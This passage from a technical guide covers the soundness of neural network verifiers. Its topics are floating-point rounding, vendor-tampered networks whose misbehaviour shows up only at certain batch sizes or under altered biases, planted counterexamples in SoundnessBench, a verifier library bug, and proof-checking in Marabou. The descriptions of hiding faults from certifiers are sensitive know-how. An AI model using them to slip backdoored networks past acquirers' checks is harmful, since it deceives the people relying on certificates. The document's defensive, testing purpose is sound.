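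The bottom row is weaker evidence than the others, since the network misbehaved in none of the environments tested. Szász and colleagues still count it against the verifiers because establishing which orders a complex system might use is very hard. That is reasonable when the environment is unknown, but if a vendor could prove that the delivered machine never uses the dangerous order, the certificate would be true for that machine.

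Changing only the batch size changed the outcome. With PyTorch on the GPU, the network with the easy trigger misclassified almost everything when it received one picture at a time, but worked normally with ten. With Flux on the CPU, the reverse happened. The same network could therefore behave differently for a vendor who tests in batches and an acquirer who feeds in single camera frames.

A basic inspection would expose these networks. They contain very large weights, and because the trigger ignores the input, an ordinary accuracy test on the delivered machine would reveal the failure. Szász and colleagues point out that an attacker could, like Zombori and colleagues, spread the weights over several layers and make the behaviour depend on the input image too, in which case an accuracy test might not reveal the failure.

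### Differences between honest platforms

Without an attacker, differences between platforms are usually small. Cordeiro and colleagues cite accuracy differences of 2.9% and 6% between platforms, but neither figure measures the effect of running the same trained network on two machines. The first comes from repeating the training on different platforms, and the second covers the whole image pipeline, including camera noise. The second figure does suggest that an acquirer should worry about the camera and the preprocessing at least as much as about rounding.

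*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence. Manino and colleagues translated networks from VNN-COMP into C programs and re-ran the counterexamples that verifiers had found for the original networks. For 2 of 208 properties, no counterexample still worked on the C program, so about 1% of the "sat" answers did not carry over. The "unsat" answers had no counterexamples to re-run, so Manino and colleagues had to rely on the verifiers' results.

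*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) instead looks for false "robust" answers, using three networks that nobody had tampered with and a certifier that computes exactly. In single precision, a search found false certificates only at radii between about 4 × 10^-8 and 2 × 10^-6. In half precision, a 16-bit format with about three decimal digits, the radii were between 4 × 10^-4 and 9 × 10^-3. A search through ordinary 8-bit images found no false certificate in single precision at the radii for which the networks were meant to be robust (0.141 to 0.3 in Euclidean distance).

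An adversary then altered the biases of the same networks so that large intermediate values cancelled in exact arithmetic but left rounding errors behind. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. The search now refuted 24 of the 9,549 certificates (0.3%) for MNIST, 204 (2.5%) for Fashion MNIST, which contains pictures of clothing, and 370 (7.9%) for CIFAR-10. The search can miss counterexamples, so the true numbers may be higher.

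Differences between platforms cannot change the predicted class if the certified margin is large enough. Let E be an upper bound on how far rounding can move the margin anywhere in the box, on any of the platforms. If the exact margin is greater than E throughout the box, every platform predicts the correct class. The margins computed on two platforms can differ by up to 2E, but both predictions are correct as long as both margins are positive.

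Suppose the margin comes from the neuron in the previous section with 1,000 inputs and S = 100, for which E is about 0.006 in single precision if earlier layers add no error. A certified margin of 0.5 is then safe, but a margin of 10^-6 has no guarantee. In half precision E rises to about 60, so neither margin is guaranteed. Many accelerators reduce this error by multiplying in half precision but keeping the running total in single precision. Still, compressing a certified single-precision network for a small device changes it far more than moving it from one computer to another.

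### Fixing the machine or the arithmetic

One option is to fix a single execution environment. If the program always adds in the same order, a verifier can follow that order with the same number format and rounding, and its interval bounds will be practically sound. Szász and colleagues consider strong assumptions like this unavoidable because the problem would otherwise take too much computation. They did not build such a verifier, so they report no network sizes or running times for one. Plain intervals would be the easiest to adapt, but they give the loosest bounds. CROWN and similar methods rearrange the network's formulas before evaluating them, so they don't naturally follow its order of operations.

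The acquirer may have to give up the fastest GPU routines, and has to check whether the certificate would still hold before installing a new driver, library or graphics card. Jia and Rinard warned that users have few ways to get sound results, especially with accelerated software.

The deployed network can also avoid floating-point arithmetic. Integers can be added in any order with the same result, as long as no total exceeds the available range. The product of two signed 8-bit integers is at most 2^14, and a 32-bit total can reach about 2^31, so a neuron can safely add roughly 130,000 such products. Few neurons have that many inputs. Fixed-point networks, which keep a fixed number of digits after the point, have a similar advantage because their rounding errors have a known limit.

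Cordeiro and colleagues describe 8-bit integers as the usual choice and note that a good conversion preserves the network's accuracy. The integer version is harder to verify because α,β-CROWN and other mainstream verifiers are designed for real numbers. It needs different methods, such as integer programming or bit-level solvers, and a certificate for the original floating-point network does not apply to it. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as a route to practical soundness but give no network sizes or costs, so an acquirer should ask the vendor for both. The acquirer should also check how the network rescales numbers between layers, because some "integer" networks use floating-point arithmetic for that step.

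### Verifying the program or encoding its rounding

Software verifiers, which look for errors in ordinary computer programs or prove that there are none, can also check the program itself. They reason about floating-point numbers bit by bit, so they can detect effects that don't occur in exact arithmetic. For example, the function x/(|x| + 1) is a common substitute for sigmoids, which are S-shaped functions that take longer to compute. It never decreases in exact arithmetic, but in single precision its value falls by about 6 × 10^-8 when x rises from 15 to 15.000003.

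Manino and colleagues tested eight software verifiers on 912 tasks, from single mathematical functions to complete networks with up to 170,000 parameters. They knew the right answer to most tasks because they had either built it into the task or tried every input. Each tool had 15 gigabytes of memory, four processor cores and 900 seconds of processor time per task. On average, the tools gave the right answer on 11% of tasks and a wrong one on 3%, so about one in five of their definite answers was wrong.

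The tools could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time. Many tasks call standard mathematical functions, so Manino and colleagues tried supplying the code for them, but this made little difference. The researchers all help develop ESBMC, one of the tools tested, so they had no obvious reason to make the results look bad. At present, an acquirer should not accept a whole-network certificate from a software verifier without other evidence. Even a correct certificate would apply only to the verified program, and a compiler that reorders the additions could still change the result.

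A solver-based verifier can include rounding in the problem it solves. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) do this in *Sound Floating-Point Neural Network Verification with MILP*, using ranges of real numbers to cover what the floating-point network can compute. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* reports that their test networks classified MNIST and Fashion MNIST pictures reduced to 7 by 7 pixels, which gives 49 inputs instead of the original 784. The networks were about a tenth the size of those in the Lipschitz paper, the smallest of which has 216,000 parameters. The method may suit a small controller, but these experiments don't show that it can handle a realistic image classifier.

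### Adding a rounding term to a Lipschitz certificate

The Lipschitz paper proposes a cheaper method. An ordinary Lipschitz certificate requires the margin at an input x to exceed L·ε, where L is the Lipschitz constant. A floating-point network has no such constant, because rounding can move its output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. The method therefore applies L only to the exact network and accounts for rounding separately. For every rival class it requires

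margin at x − L·ε − E_x − E_ball > 0

Here the margin is the one the deployed network computes, E_x bounds the rounding error at x, and E_ball bounds it at every input within distance ε of x. The argument goes from the computed margin at x to the exact margin at x, then to the exact margin at a neighbouring input, and finally to the computed margin at that input. The first and last steps must each account for rounding error.

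The error limits come from a calculation that goes through the network layer by layer. If D_k limits the distance between the computed and the exact output of layer k, then

D_k = a_k·D_(k−1) + b_k, with D_0 = 0

The factor a_k bounds how much the layer can magnify incoming error. The term b_k bounds the rounding error that the layer adds, which grows with the number of inputs and the size of the weights and values passing through the layer. A separate check rules out overflow, where a number becomes too large for the format.

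The bound on the new error holds for any order of adding the products, so the method doesn't have to find the worst order, a problem that Szász and colleagues suspect is NP-hard. But the bound may be much larger than the real error. The computer-checked proof covers only one order, and the extension to the others relies on a standard result in numerical analysis.

The paper tests six fully connected networks with between about 216,000 and 4.2 million weights, calculated from their layer widths. HIGGS is a set of particle-physics measurements, and the two EMNIST sets contain handwritten characters. The table gives the percentage of test inputs that the method certified in single precision. For the last column, the vendor also runs the network in double precision before delivery and uses the measured values to tighten the error limits.

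| Network | Exact arithmetic assumed | Rounding included | Rounding included, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Fashion MNIST | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |
| HIGGS, width 1,024 | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 86.17 | 85.01 | 85.66 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 77.75 | 74.06 | 76.24 |

The loss is large on CIFAR-10 because its inputs are much larger relative to the certified radius, and larger values allow larger rounding errors. The size of the network is not the cause, since the 62-class EMNIST network has the same hidden layers as the CIFAR-10 network and loses little.

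Preparing a network took between 5.5 and 192 seconds, and each input then took 2 to 16 milliseconds on a laptop. The method rejected every false certificate that the earlier searches had found, and it certified nothing for the tampered networks at their standard radii. In double precision, accounting for rounding lost no certificates. In half precision, the method certified nothing, even for networks that had not been tampered with.

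The paper compares these results with GPUPoly, the GPU version of DeepPoly. In exact arithmetic, GPUPoly verified between 41% and 97% of test inputs on the five image networks, counting an input only if the network also classified it correctly. With its own allowance for single-precision rounding, it verified 90.46% on MNIST but no more than 0.02% on the other four. The paper calls GPUPoly's framework, ERAN, sound for floating-point execution, but Szász and colleagues dispute such claims when the order of operations can vary. A vendor who claims floating-point soundness should therefore specify which number format and order of operations the claim covers.

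The Lipschitz method was tested on networks specially trained to keep L small, and its certifier handles only fully connected ReLU networks. It also measures Euclidean distance. For a picture with 784 pixels, a Euclidean radius of 0.3 covers a change of only about 0.0107 in every pixel at once, so it can't replace a certificate for a per-pixel radius of 0.1. The theory doesn't cover merged operations or special hardware routines. For a network that fits these limits, though, this is the most practical of the replies, and an acquirer with the weights could run the check without the vendor's help.

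### What the certificate must state

The certificate should apply only to the environment it describes, unless the vendor supplies an error limit that covers other environments. The description should include at least the following:

- **File hash.** A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if anyone alters the file. The vendor should give one for the network that the verifier analysed, and others for the converted or compiled file that runs and for the preprocessing code. If the first two files differ, the vendor has to explain how it knows that they compute the same function.
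- **Number format.** This includes the format of the weights, of the values passed between layers and of the running totals. The vendor should also state whether the program replaces extremely small numbers with zero. The Lipschitz paper found that TensorFlow does so in single and double precision and offers no supported way to turn this off.
- **Library versions.** The list should cover the framework, the runtime, the mathematical and GPU libraries, the driver and the compiler, along with any settings that fix the choice of algorithm or allow the software to merge layers.
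- **Hardware.** The vendor should name the exact processor and accelerator, and the number of threads if the network runs on a CPU.
- **Batch size.** If the system handles one frame at a time in normal use and ten when it is busy, the certificate has to cover both.

The acquirer can check the hashes in minutes. It should then run the named inputs on the delivered machine, at every batch size in use, and compare the scores with those in the vendor's logs. If any score differs by more than the stated error limit, the certificate does not apply to the delivered system. Matching scores prove nothing about the other inputs in each box.

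## Testing a verifier for software defects

A programming mistake can make a verifier give wrong answers even when the files match and the arithmetic is careful. Programmers usually look for mistakes by running software on cases whose right answers they know. For a verifier, the right answer is known to be "sat" if an attack finds a counterexample and "unsat" if plain interval bounds prove the property. But people use verifiers for the cases in between, where attacks find nothing and simple bounds are too loose, so nobody knows the right answer.

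One of the competition's problem sets illustrates this. It consists of 200 robustness problems for vision transformers, which are image classifiers that use the same kind of layers as language models. The α,β-CROWN team compiled the set and removed images for which an attack could find a counterexample or simple bounds could prove robustness. In the report by Ladner and colleagues, the team warns that the set may therefore fail to expose unsound tools. In 2023 Marabou, an established open-source verifier, reported that it had proved the whole set, which turned out to be wrong. In 2026 ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, answered "unsat" on all 200 problems, while the next best tool did so on 123. Either ACT is far ahead of its rivals on transformers or some of its answers are wrong, and the competition's rules provide no way to determine which.

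### Planting a counterexample

*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tests verifiers on networks that are known not to be robust. Each network is trained to contain a counterexample that is hidden from attacks, so a verifier that returns "unsat", meaning the network is robust, is wrong. The counterexample is hidden because most verifiers begin with a quick attack. If that attack found it, the verifier would return "sat" and stop before running the code that computes bounds.

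For each network, the procedure is as follows.

1. Draw 20 random inputs and give each a random correct class, 0 or 1. Put a box of radius 0.2 or 0.5 around each input, and draw again if any boxes overlap.
2. In ten of the boxes, choose a point to become the counterexample. Every coordinate of this point differs from the centre by between 98% and 100% of the radius, so the point lies close to a corner.
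3. Train the network to misclassify the ten chosen points and to classify everything else in the 20 boxes correctly.
4. Attack the trained network much harder than during training, and drop every planted instance in which an attack finds a counterexample.

The third step is the difficult one. Training minimises a number called the loss, which here is the sum of a planting loss and a robustness loss. For each chosen point, the planting loss is

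max(0, score of the correct class − score of the wrong class + 0.01)

The capped loss drops to zero once the wrong class leads by 0.01. The usual loss for classifiers would keep pushing the lead higher, and a large lead makes the counterexample easier to find. In trials on four networks, between 0 and 1.2 out of ten counterexamples stayed hidden on average with the usual loss, compared with between 5.8 and 10 with the capped loss.

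The robustness loss comes from adversarial training. In every pass through the data, an attack looks for the point in each box where the network does worst, and training corrects the network there. This conflicts with the planting loss, which trains the network to fail at one point in a box that adversarial training is meant to make entirely safe. Zhou and colleagues found that correcting the newest point often undid the corrections at earlier ones, so they train on a sliding window of the points from the last 300 passes. With a window of one or ten passes, they got no hidden counterexamples.

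The training attack, projected gradient descent, starts at a random point in the box and moves step by step towards a lower margin. It uses up to 150 starting points and 150 steps. The final filter uses 1,000 starting points and 5,000 steps, and adds AutoAttack, a collection of attacks. The filter kept 206 of the 260 planted counterexamples. They lie in very small misclassified regions. On two networks that Zhou and colleagues measured, the nearest correctly classified point was on average 0.00026 and 0.00073 away.

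The ten boxes without a planted point are decoys, included so that developers cannot assume "sat" is always right. No attack found a counterexample in any of the 260 decoys, but that does not prove none exists. The 2025 competition version had no decoys, and its public description, which Kaulen and colleagues reprint, stated that every instance was "sat". A tool could therefore have avoided every error in that set by never answering "unsat".

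### False answers from three verifiers

The benchmark has 26 networks in nine architectures, with inputs of 10, 25 or 75 numbers. Zhou and colleagues kept the networks small because a run that times out reveals no bugs. They tested α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, PyRAT and the 2023 and 2024 versions of Marabou, with a limit of 100 seconds per instance. They ran α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT twice, once splitting neurons and once splitting inputs. The table gives the percentage of hidden counterexamples for which each tool wrongly returned "unsat", on the five networks where this happened.

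| Network | Hidden counter-examples | α,β-CROWN, neurons | α,β-CROWN, inputs | NeuralSAT, neurons | NeuralSAT, inputs | Marabou 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average pooling, radius 0.2, 75 inputs | 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Average pooling, radius 0.5, 25 inputs | 9 | 100 | 66.7 | 100 | 33.3 | 0 |
| Tanh, radius 0.2, 75 inputs | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Vision transformer, radius 0.2, 25 inputs | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90 |
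| Vision transformer, radius 0.2, 75 inputs | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The top row is based on a single instance. Huan Zhang, the α,β-CROWN team's faculty adviser, helped create the benchmark, so the result against α,β-CROWN does not come from a rival.

No tool gave a false "unsat" on the 16 networks that contain only convolutional or fully connected layers with ReLU, which account for 137 of the hidden counterexamples. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou gave no false "unsat" on any network, though neither could handle the transformers.

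Those two clean records are weaker evidence of soundness than they seem. PyRAT and the 2024 Marabou proved none of the decoys on the average-pooling networks or on the networks with tanh, an S-shaped activation function. Because they never answered "unsat" on those networks, they could not have given a false "unsat" there. Their clean results are some evidence of soundness on the 16 ReLU networks, where PyRAT proved between 12.5% and 45% of the decoys, depending on the architecture, and Marabou between 15% and 45%.

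### The average-pooling defect

The false answers from α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT came from an error in how auto_LiRPA, the software library both tools use to compute bounds, handled average pooling. An average-pooling layer shrinks an image by sliding a small window across it and keeping only the average of the pixels at each position. The *kernel size* is the width of the window, and the *stride* is how far it moves each time. The library treated the two as always equal, which would mean the windows lie side by side without overlapping. When they differed, it returned unsound bounds without warning.

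As a simplified example, suppose a layer averages a row of five pixels using a window of three and a stride of two, so it averages pixels 1 to 3 and then pixels 3 to 5. Let the margin be the sum of the two averages, and let each pixel change by up to ε. Pixel 3 counts twice, so the margin can fall by 2ε. A calculation that assigns each pixel to only one window gives a maximum fall of 5ε/3. The resulting lower bound on the margin is too high, which can lead to a false "unsat".

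Zhou and colleagues sent their test cases to the library's developers, who fixed the defect, and both verifiers now include the fix. They had tested the 2024 competition version of α,β-CROWN, so a network certified with that version or an earlier one needs to be verified again if it has an average-pooling layer whose stride and kernel size differ. An acquirer can find the stride and kernel size in the ONNX file.

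Nobody has explained the fault in Marabou, though the tool's developers suspect that it comes from the way Marabou interacts with Gurobi's quadratic programming engine. The 2024 version gave no false answers on the tanh network, but it also proved nothing there, so the fault may still exist.

### When two verifiers agree

If an acquirer had used NeuralSAT to check certificates from the faulty α,β-CROWN, with both tools splitting neurons, the two would have given the same wrong answer for all nine hidden counterexamples on the average-pooling network. Two tools that fail independently, each on one instance in a hundred, fail together on about one in 10,000. But if a shared library causes both failures, they fail together on about one in a hundred, and the second run adds almost no evidence.

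Three tools in the 2026 competition build on auto_LiRPA: α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal verifier from RWTH Aachen. Bright, from the University of Kent, implements much of the same published mathematics in its own code, so it would share a mistake in that mathematics but probably not a bug in auto_LiRPA.

Gurobi is another common dependency. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both use it, and it is optional for ACT and nnenum. In the report by Ladner and colleagues, the developers of Bright and Vibecheck also list it, although the overview table shows no licence for either tool. Some tools also share developers: the same group at Vanderbilt University writes NNV and n2v, and nnenum and Vibecheck both come from Stony Brook University. Developers who misread the definition of an operation when writing one tool may well make the same mistake in another.

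Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding assistant, and it includes bound optimisation in the style of α-CROWN. Without closely comparing the code, an acquirer cannot know whether the assistant reproduced parts of existing verifiers, including their mistakes.

PyRAT or CORA would be a better choice than NeuralSAT for checking a certificate from α,β-CROWN, because their descriptions mention neither auto_LiRPA nor Gurobi. They would still read the same network and property files as α,β-CROWN, so agreement between the tools would not be evidence that those files are correct.

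### Other ways to find defects

*Differential testing* runs several verifiers on the same problems and looks for contradictions, so it needs no planted counterexamples. If two tools disagree, running the network on the input supplied with the "sat" answer shows which is wrong. In *DelBugV*, Elsaleh and Katz (2023) collected 13 such cases from the 2021 competition, involving Marabou, NNV, nnenum and NeuralVerification.jl. The method misses any error that all the tools share, and any false "unsat" on a problem where the other tools run out of time.

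A test can also use logical formulas with known answers. The SAT ReLU set in the 2026 competition starts from 100 random formulas, half of which have a solution. It encodes each formula as a small ReLU network that has a counterexample exactly when the formula has a solution. Both "sat" and "unsat" answers from a verifier can therefore be checked, which is an advantage over the decoys in SoundnessBench. But every network in the set has one hidden layer and no pooling, so the set could not have revealed the auto_LiRPA defect.

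Other checks test the verifier's intermediate results. ACT runs the network on sample inputs from the box and compares each neuron's value with the range it computed for that neuron. A value outside the range proves that the range is wrong. Suppose the code for the first layer of the two-neuron network from the start uses W instead of |W|. The half-width of x1 − x2 then comes out as 1 − 1 = 0 instead of 2, so the computed range for h2 contains only 0. The lower bound on the margin becomes 3 − 2 − 0 = 1 and the answer is "unsat". That happens to be correct, so a test of final answers would miss the bug. Running the network at (0.5, −0.2) exposes it, because h2 is 0.7 there.

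Random sampling finds only large errors of this kind. If a neuron adds 1,000 inputs that each vary between −1 and 1, the sum can reach 1,000, but a random sample typically gives about 18, so a range ten times too narrow would pass the check. For neurons in the first layer, a tester can avoid this by setting each input to the end of its range that maximizes or minimizes the sum. The check also requires access to the verifier's intermediate results, which outsiders may not have for a closed-source tool such as PyRAT.

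*ConstraintFlow* (2024) checks a verifier's mathematical rules instead of its results. Developers use a small special-purpose language to describe how bounds pass through each operation, and a program tries to prove that the rule is sound. When the researchers inserted random mistakes, such as a minus for a plus or a lower bound in place of an upper one, the program detected unsoundness in every operation, usually within a second for the basic ones. The fast code that users run can still implement a correct rule incorrectly.

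A verifier's wrong answer can be hard to debug because the network that triggers it may have thousands of neurons. DelBugV shrinks the network automatically. It tries a simplification, runs the faulty verifier and a second, trusted one on the smaller network, and keeps the change if they still disagree. Its most productive step replaces each ReLU in a layer with its input if the ReLU is active at the counterexample, and with zero if it is inactive. This makes the layer linear without changing the network's output at the counterexample, and DelBugV then merges the layer with the next one.

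Elsaleh and Katz removed 96.8% of the neurons on average across their 13 cases, shrinking one network from 1,306 neurons to 11. The trusted verifier may itself give a wrong answer after a simplification, so they suggest using several. An acquirer who knows a planted counterexample could do without a trusted verifier, because running the shrunken network on that input shows whether "sat" is still the right answer. Shrinking also lets a vendor report a bug without handing over a confidential network.

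### How much a clean test proves

A false "unsat" on a planted counterexample proves that the verifier is unsound, as long as the counterexample is clear enough to rule out rounding error as the cause. Finding no false "unsat" is much weaker evidence of soundness. Zhou and colleagues tested how large a fault could go undetected by deliberately adding faults to α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT and running them on four of the convolutional networks. When they made every input and intermediate range too narrow, no false "unsat" appeared until the ranges had lost between 26% and 50% of their width. When they made the verifiers discard random subproblems during branch and bound, the first false "unsat" appeared only once 38% to 45% were discarded.

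The likely reason is that these networks are hard to verify. A range that is too narrow leads to a false "unsat" only if the verifier completes its proof within the time limit, and α,β-CROWN proved fewer than half of the decoys on these networks.

Passing a large number of tests can also be misleading. A clean run on all 206 counterexamples would rule out a failure rate above about 1.4% with 95% confidence only if errors occurred at random. The auto_LiRPA defect depended on one setting of one type of layer, so no number of tests on other layers would have found it. Even tests on the right type of layer did not always reveal it. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT gave no false answers on another average-pooling network, which had ten hidden counterexamples.

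Manino and colleagues add that a verifier may reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. Several of the software verifiers they tested made no mistakes, but the researchers could not rule out that some of the correct verdicts were "lucky guesses".

### Planting counterexamples in the vendor's architecture

SoundnessBench is public, so developers can fix their tools until they pass it. An acquirer learns more from instances the vendor has never seen, with the same layers as the delivered network. The acquirer needs only a description of the architecture to build them, not the vendor's weights.

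1. **Get the details.** The vendor should list every type of layer with its settings, including stride, kernel size, padding and activation function. It should also name the verifier's version, options and time limit. Options matter: on the average-pooling network with nine hidden counterexamples, NeuralSAT missed all nine when it split neurons but only three when it split inputs.
2. **Build small copies.** Keep every type of layer and its settings, but reduce the number of neurons until the verifier can prove most of the decoys. If it proves none, the test is worthless.
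3. **Plant and filter.** The training code for SoundnessBench is public. Results vary between training runs: in five runs on one average-pooling network, Zhou and colleagues got 9, 10, 9, 9 and 4 hidden counterexamples out of ten. The acquirer should therefore train several networks, and should run each planted input on the deployment machine to confirm that the network misclassifies it by more than the rounding error.
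4. **Mix in decoys.** Use at least as many decoys as planted instances, give the files neutral names and shuffle them. Nobody outside the test team should know which is which.
5. **Run the verifier without the vendor.** A vendor who recognises a small test network can treat it with special care. If the licence forces the vendor to do the runs, the acquirer should watch them or at least demand the complete logs.

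Another test takes less work, if the acquirer has the delivered network and can switch off the verifier's opening attack. The acquirer enlarges the radius around a few named inputs until an ordinary attack finds counterexamples, then runs the verifier on those boxes with its own attack switched off. Any "unsat" result is again certainly wrong. This test covers the real network at full size, but it is less sensitive because a faulty proof is less likely to miss large, obvious regions of counterexamples.

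One false "unsat" is enough reason to suspend every certificate produced with the same verifier version and settings until the vendor has found the cause and shown which networks it affects. Telling the vendor which instances failed reveals that those instances have counterexamples, so testing the repaired version requires newly trained networks.

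## Asking for a proof that a second program can check

Tests of this kind can show that a verifier is faulty, but a verifier that passes them all may still be wrong about the vendor's network. An acquirer can also ask for a proof file for each answer. If the program that reads the file, the *proof checker*, works correctly and accepts it, the answer can be trusted even if the verifier has bugs or rounding errors. Verifiers are usually too complex to verify, as Cordeiro and colleagues point out, so the effort goes into making the much simpler checker reliable.

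In 2022 Isac and colleagues knew of no neural network verifier that produced proofs of its "unsat" answers. They added proof production to Marabou, and most later work builds on theirs.

### From search tree to proof tree

Marabou describes a network by linear equations, a lower and an upper bound for each variable, and a list of ReLU constraints. It first ignores the ReLU constraints and looks for a solution to the equations and bounds with the simplex algorithm, a standard linear programming method. If no solution exists, the answer is "unsat". If a solution exists but breaks a ReLU constraint, Marabou can split on a neuron, as in branch and bound, and start again on each case. The splits form a tree, whose leaves are the cases that Marabou did not split further. The answer is "unsat" once the linear constraints contradict each other at every leaf.

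The proof is a tree of the same shape. Each leaf holds a *Farkas vector*, which is a list of multipliers, one for each equation. By a theorem called the Farkas lemma, a suitable vector exists whenever the linear constraints contradict each other. Write the equations as A·v = 0, where v lists the variables, and let l_j and u_j be the bounds of variable v_j. The checker multiplies each equation by its number in the vector and adds the results, which gives a single equation

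c_1·v_1 + c_2·v_2 + … + c_n·v_n = 0

It then computes the maximum of the left-hand side within the bounds, using u_j where c_j is positive and l_j where c_j is negative. If this maximum is below zero, the left-hand side can never equal zero, so the case contains no counterexample.

Marabou produces the vectors with little extra work, because the simplex algorithm only adds multiples of equations to one another. Every equation it derives is therefore a combination of the original ones, and Marabou records the multipliers.

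The checker walks through the tree from the root. It confirms that the root matches the query and that each split covers both states of a ReLU, since a faulty verifier could otherwise omit the case that contains the counterexample. It then checks the vector at each leaf. Isac and colleagues say the checker's arithmetic is more stable than the verifier's partly because none of these steps requires division.

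### Bounds that pass through a ReLU

Verifiers avoid many splits by tightening bounds along the way. A Farkas vector can justify a bound that follows from the linear equations, but some bounds follow only from the shape of the ReLU function. Marabou stores these as *lemmas*. A lemma consists of the new bound, the rule that produced it, and a Farkas vector for the bound that the rule started from. With b for a neuron's input and h for its output, the five rules are:

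| Known bound | New bound |
|---|---|
| h ≥ c, with c positive | b ≥ c |
| b ≥ c, with c positive | h ≥ c |
| h ≤ c | b ≤ c |
| b ≤ c, with c zero or negative | h ≤ 0 |
| b ≤ c, with c positive | h ≤ c |

The checker has this list built in and rejects a lemma that follows any other rule.

A single run can tighten bounds many thousands of times, and most of these steps contribute nothing to the final contradiction. Marabou therefore doesn't store a proof for each step that uses only the equations. It keeps two vectors for every variable, one explaining the current lower bound and the other the current upper bound, and updates them whenever a bound changes. Their memory use depends on the number of variables and equations, not on the number of steps.

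### The proof for the two-neuron network

The two-neuron network from the start has h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2) and margin 3 − h1 − h2, with x1 and x2 between −1 and 1. A counterexample would need a margin of zero or less, so h1 + h2 would have to be at least 3. Write b1 and b2 for the neurons' inputs and s for h1 + h2. The query then has three equations,

E1: x1 + x2 − b1 = 0
E2: x1 − x2 − b2 = 0
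E3: h1 + h2 − s = 0

and the condition s ≥ 3. An active neuron adds another equation, E4: b1 − h1 = 0 for neuron 1 and E5: b2 − h2 = 0 for neuron 2, and its input is then at least 0. An inactive neuron has output 0.

The proof needs one lemma, h2 ≤ 2. It follows from the last rule in the table, because b2 equals x1 − x2 by E2 and is therefore at most 2. The tree then splits on neuron 1 and, if neuron 1 is active, on neuron 2, which gives three leaves. All the multipliers happen to be 0 or 1, so the table only lists which equations to add.

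| Leaf | Equations to add | Sum | Highest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 inactive | E3 | h1 + h2 − s | 0 + 2 − 3 = −1 |
| Only neuron 1 active | E1, E3, E4 | x1 + x2 + h2 − s | 1 + 1 + 0 − 3 = −1 |
| Both active | E1 to E5 | 2·x1 − s | 2 − 3 = −1 |

In the bottom row, b1, b2, h1, h2 and x2 all cancel, leaving 2·x1 = s. So 2·x1 must be at least 3, which is impossible because x1 is at most 1. The checker finds a value below zero at each of the three leaves and accepts the proof.

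The same result can also be proved without a split. Since each output is at most 2 and their sum is at least 3, each must be at least 1. By the first rule, both inputs are then at least 1, so both neurons are active and the bottom row completes the proof. Lemmas like these can replace branches of the tree, so a verifier that finds good ones produces a shorter proof.

The −1 at each leaf also helps an acquirer who wants a safety margin against rounding in the deployed network. If the property file requires a margin above 0.5, the condition becomes s ≥ 2.5 and the same vectors give −0.5 at every leaf. The old proof therefore covers the stricter property without a new search.

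### A wrong multiplier

Suppose the verifier writes 0.4 where the multiplier for E5 should be 1. At the bottom leaf, b2 and h2 no longer cancel, and the checker gets

2·x1 − 0.6·b2 + 0.6·h2 − s

Its highest value is 2 − 0 + 1.2 − 3 = 0.2, which isn't below zero, so the checker rejects the proof. If the verifier had written 0.9, the highest value would have been −0.8 and the proof would still be valid. The multipliers don't need to be exactly right, because the checker keeps any terms that don't cancel and assumes their worst-case values. The verifier can therefore search with ordinary floating-point arithmetic and still produce a valid proof, provided the highest value is far enough below zero that the errors don't raise it to zero or above.

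*Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (Gokavarapu, 2025) describes a stricter proof format in which every constraint is an inequality. The checker tests that no multiplier is negative, that all the variables cancel exactly, and that the constants add up to a contradiction. With both neurons active, the constraints reduce to −2·x1 ≤ −3 and x1 ≤ 1. The multipliers 1 and 2 give 0 ≤ −1, which is false, so the proof is valid. The multipliers 1 and 1.9 give −0.1·x1 ≤ −1.1. The constant is more negative than before, but the checker rejects the proof because x1 has not cancelled. A solver's tolerance can let a leftover term like this through.

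If the checker rejects a proof, the acquirer learns only that this file does not prove the property. The property may still be true, as in the example, where the margin is at least 1 whatever the file contains.

Isac and colleagues therefore added a second attempt, in which their checker passes each failed leaf to cvc5, a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver. SMT solvers typically use exact arithmetic. They are much too slow for whole networks, but Marabou has done most of the difficult splitting by the time it reaches a leaf.

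### What the first proofs cost

Isac and colleagues tested their method on ACAS Xu, a family of 45 networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons. They checked four safety properties per network, for a total of 180 queries. Marabou returned "unsat" for 113 of them.

The 113 proofs had more than 1.46 million leaves, of which the checker rejected 77. It accepted every leaf for 97 of the queries (86%). Most of the other 16 had only a few rejected leaves each, but one had many, which Isac and colleagues attribute to numerical problems in the query itself. When they passed the 77 rejected leaves to cvc5, it proved each one in under 20 seconds. All 113 answers were therefore correct, but an acquirer who treated every rejection as a refutation would have discarded 16 of them.

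Producing the proofs added 5.7% to the running time on average, and checking a proof took less time than solving the query. The 5.7% covers only the extra bookkeeping. Isac and colleagues had switched off Marabou's bound-tightening methods that the proofs did not yet cover, which can slow the search itself. *Marabou 2.0* (2024), a later paper on the tool, reports that proof production still supports only a subset of Marabou's features.

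No method is likely to keep every proof short. A counterexample is a short proof of "sat", but Isac and colleagues explain that proofs of "unsat" can be as short in general only if NP equals coNP. Whether the two are equal is an open problem, but few expect them to be.

### Removing what the proof does not need

Memory became the main obstacle. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) reran the 180 ACAS Xu queries with 16 gigabytes of memory, and 57 ran out. The completed proofs contained about 302,000 vectors on average. Each vector has roughly 600 entries, so at eight bytes per entry, an average proof would take up about 1.5 gigabytes if stored in full.

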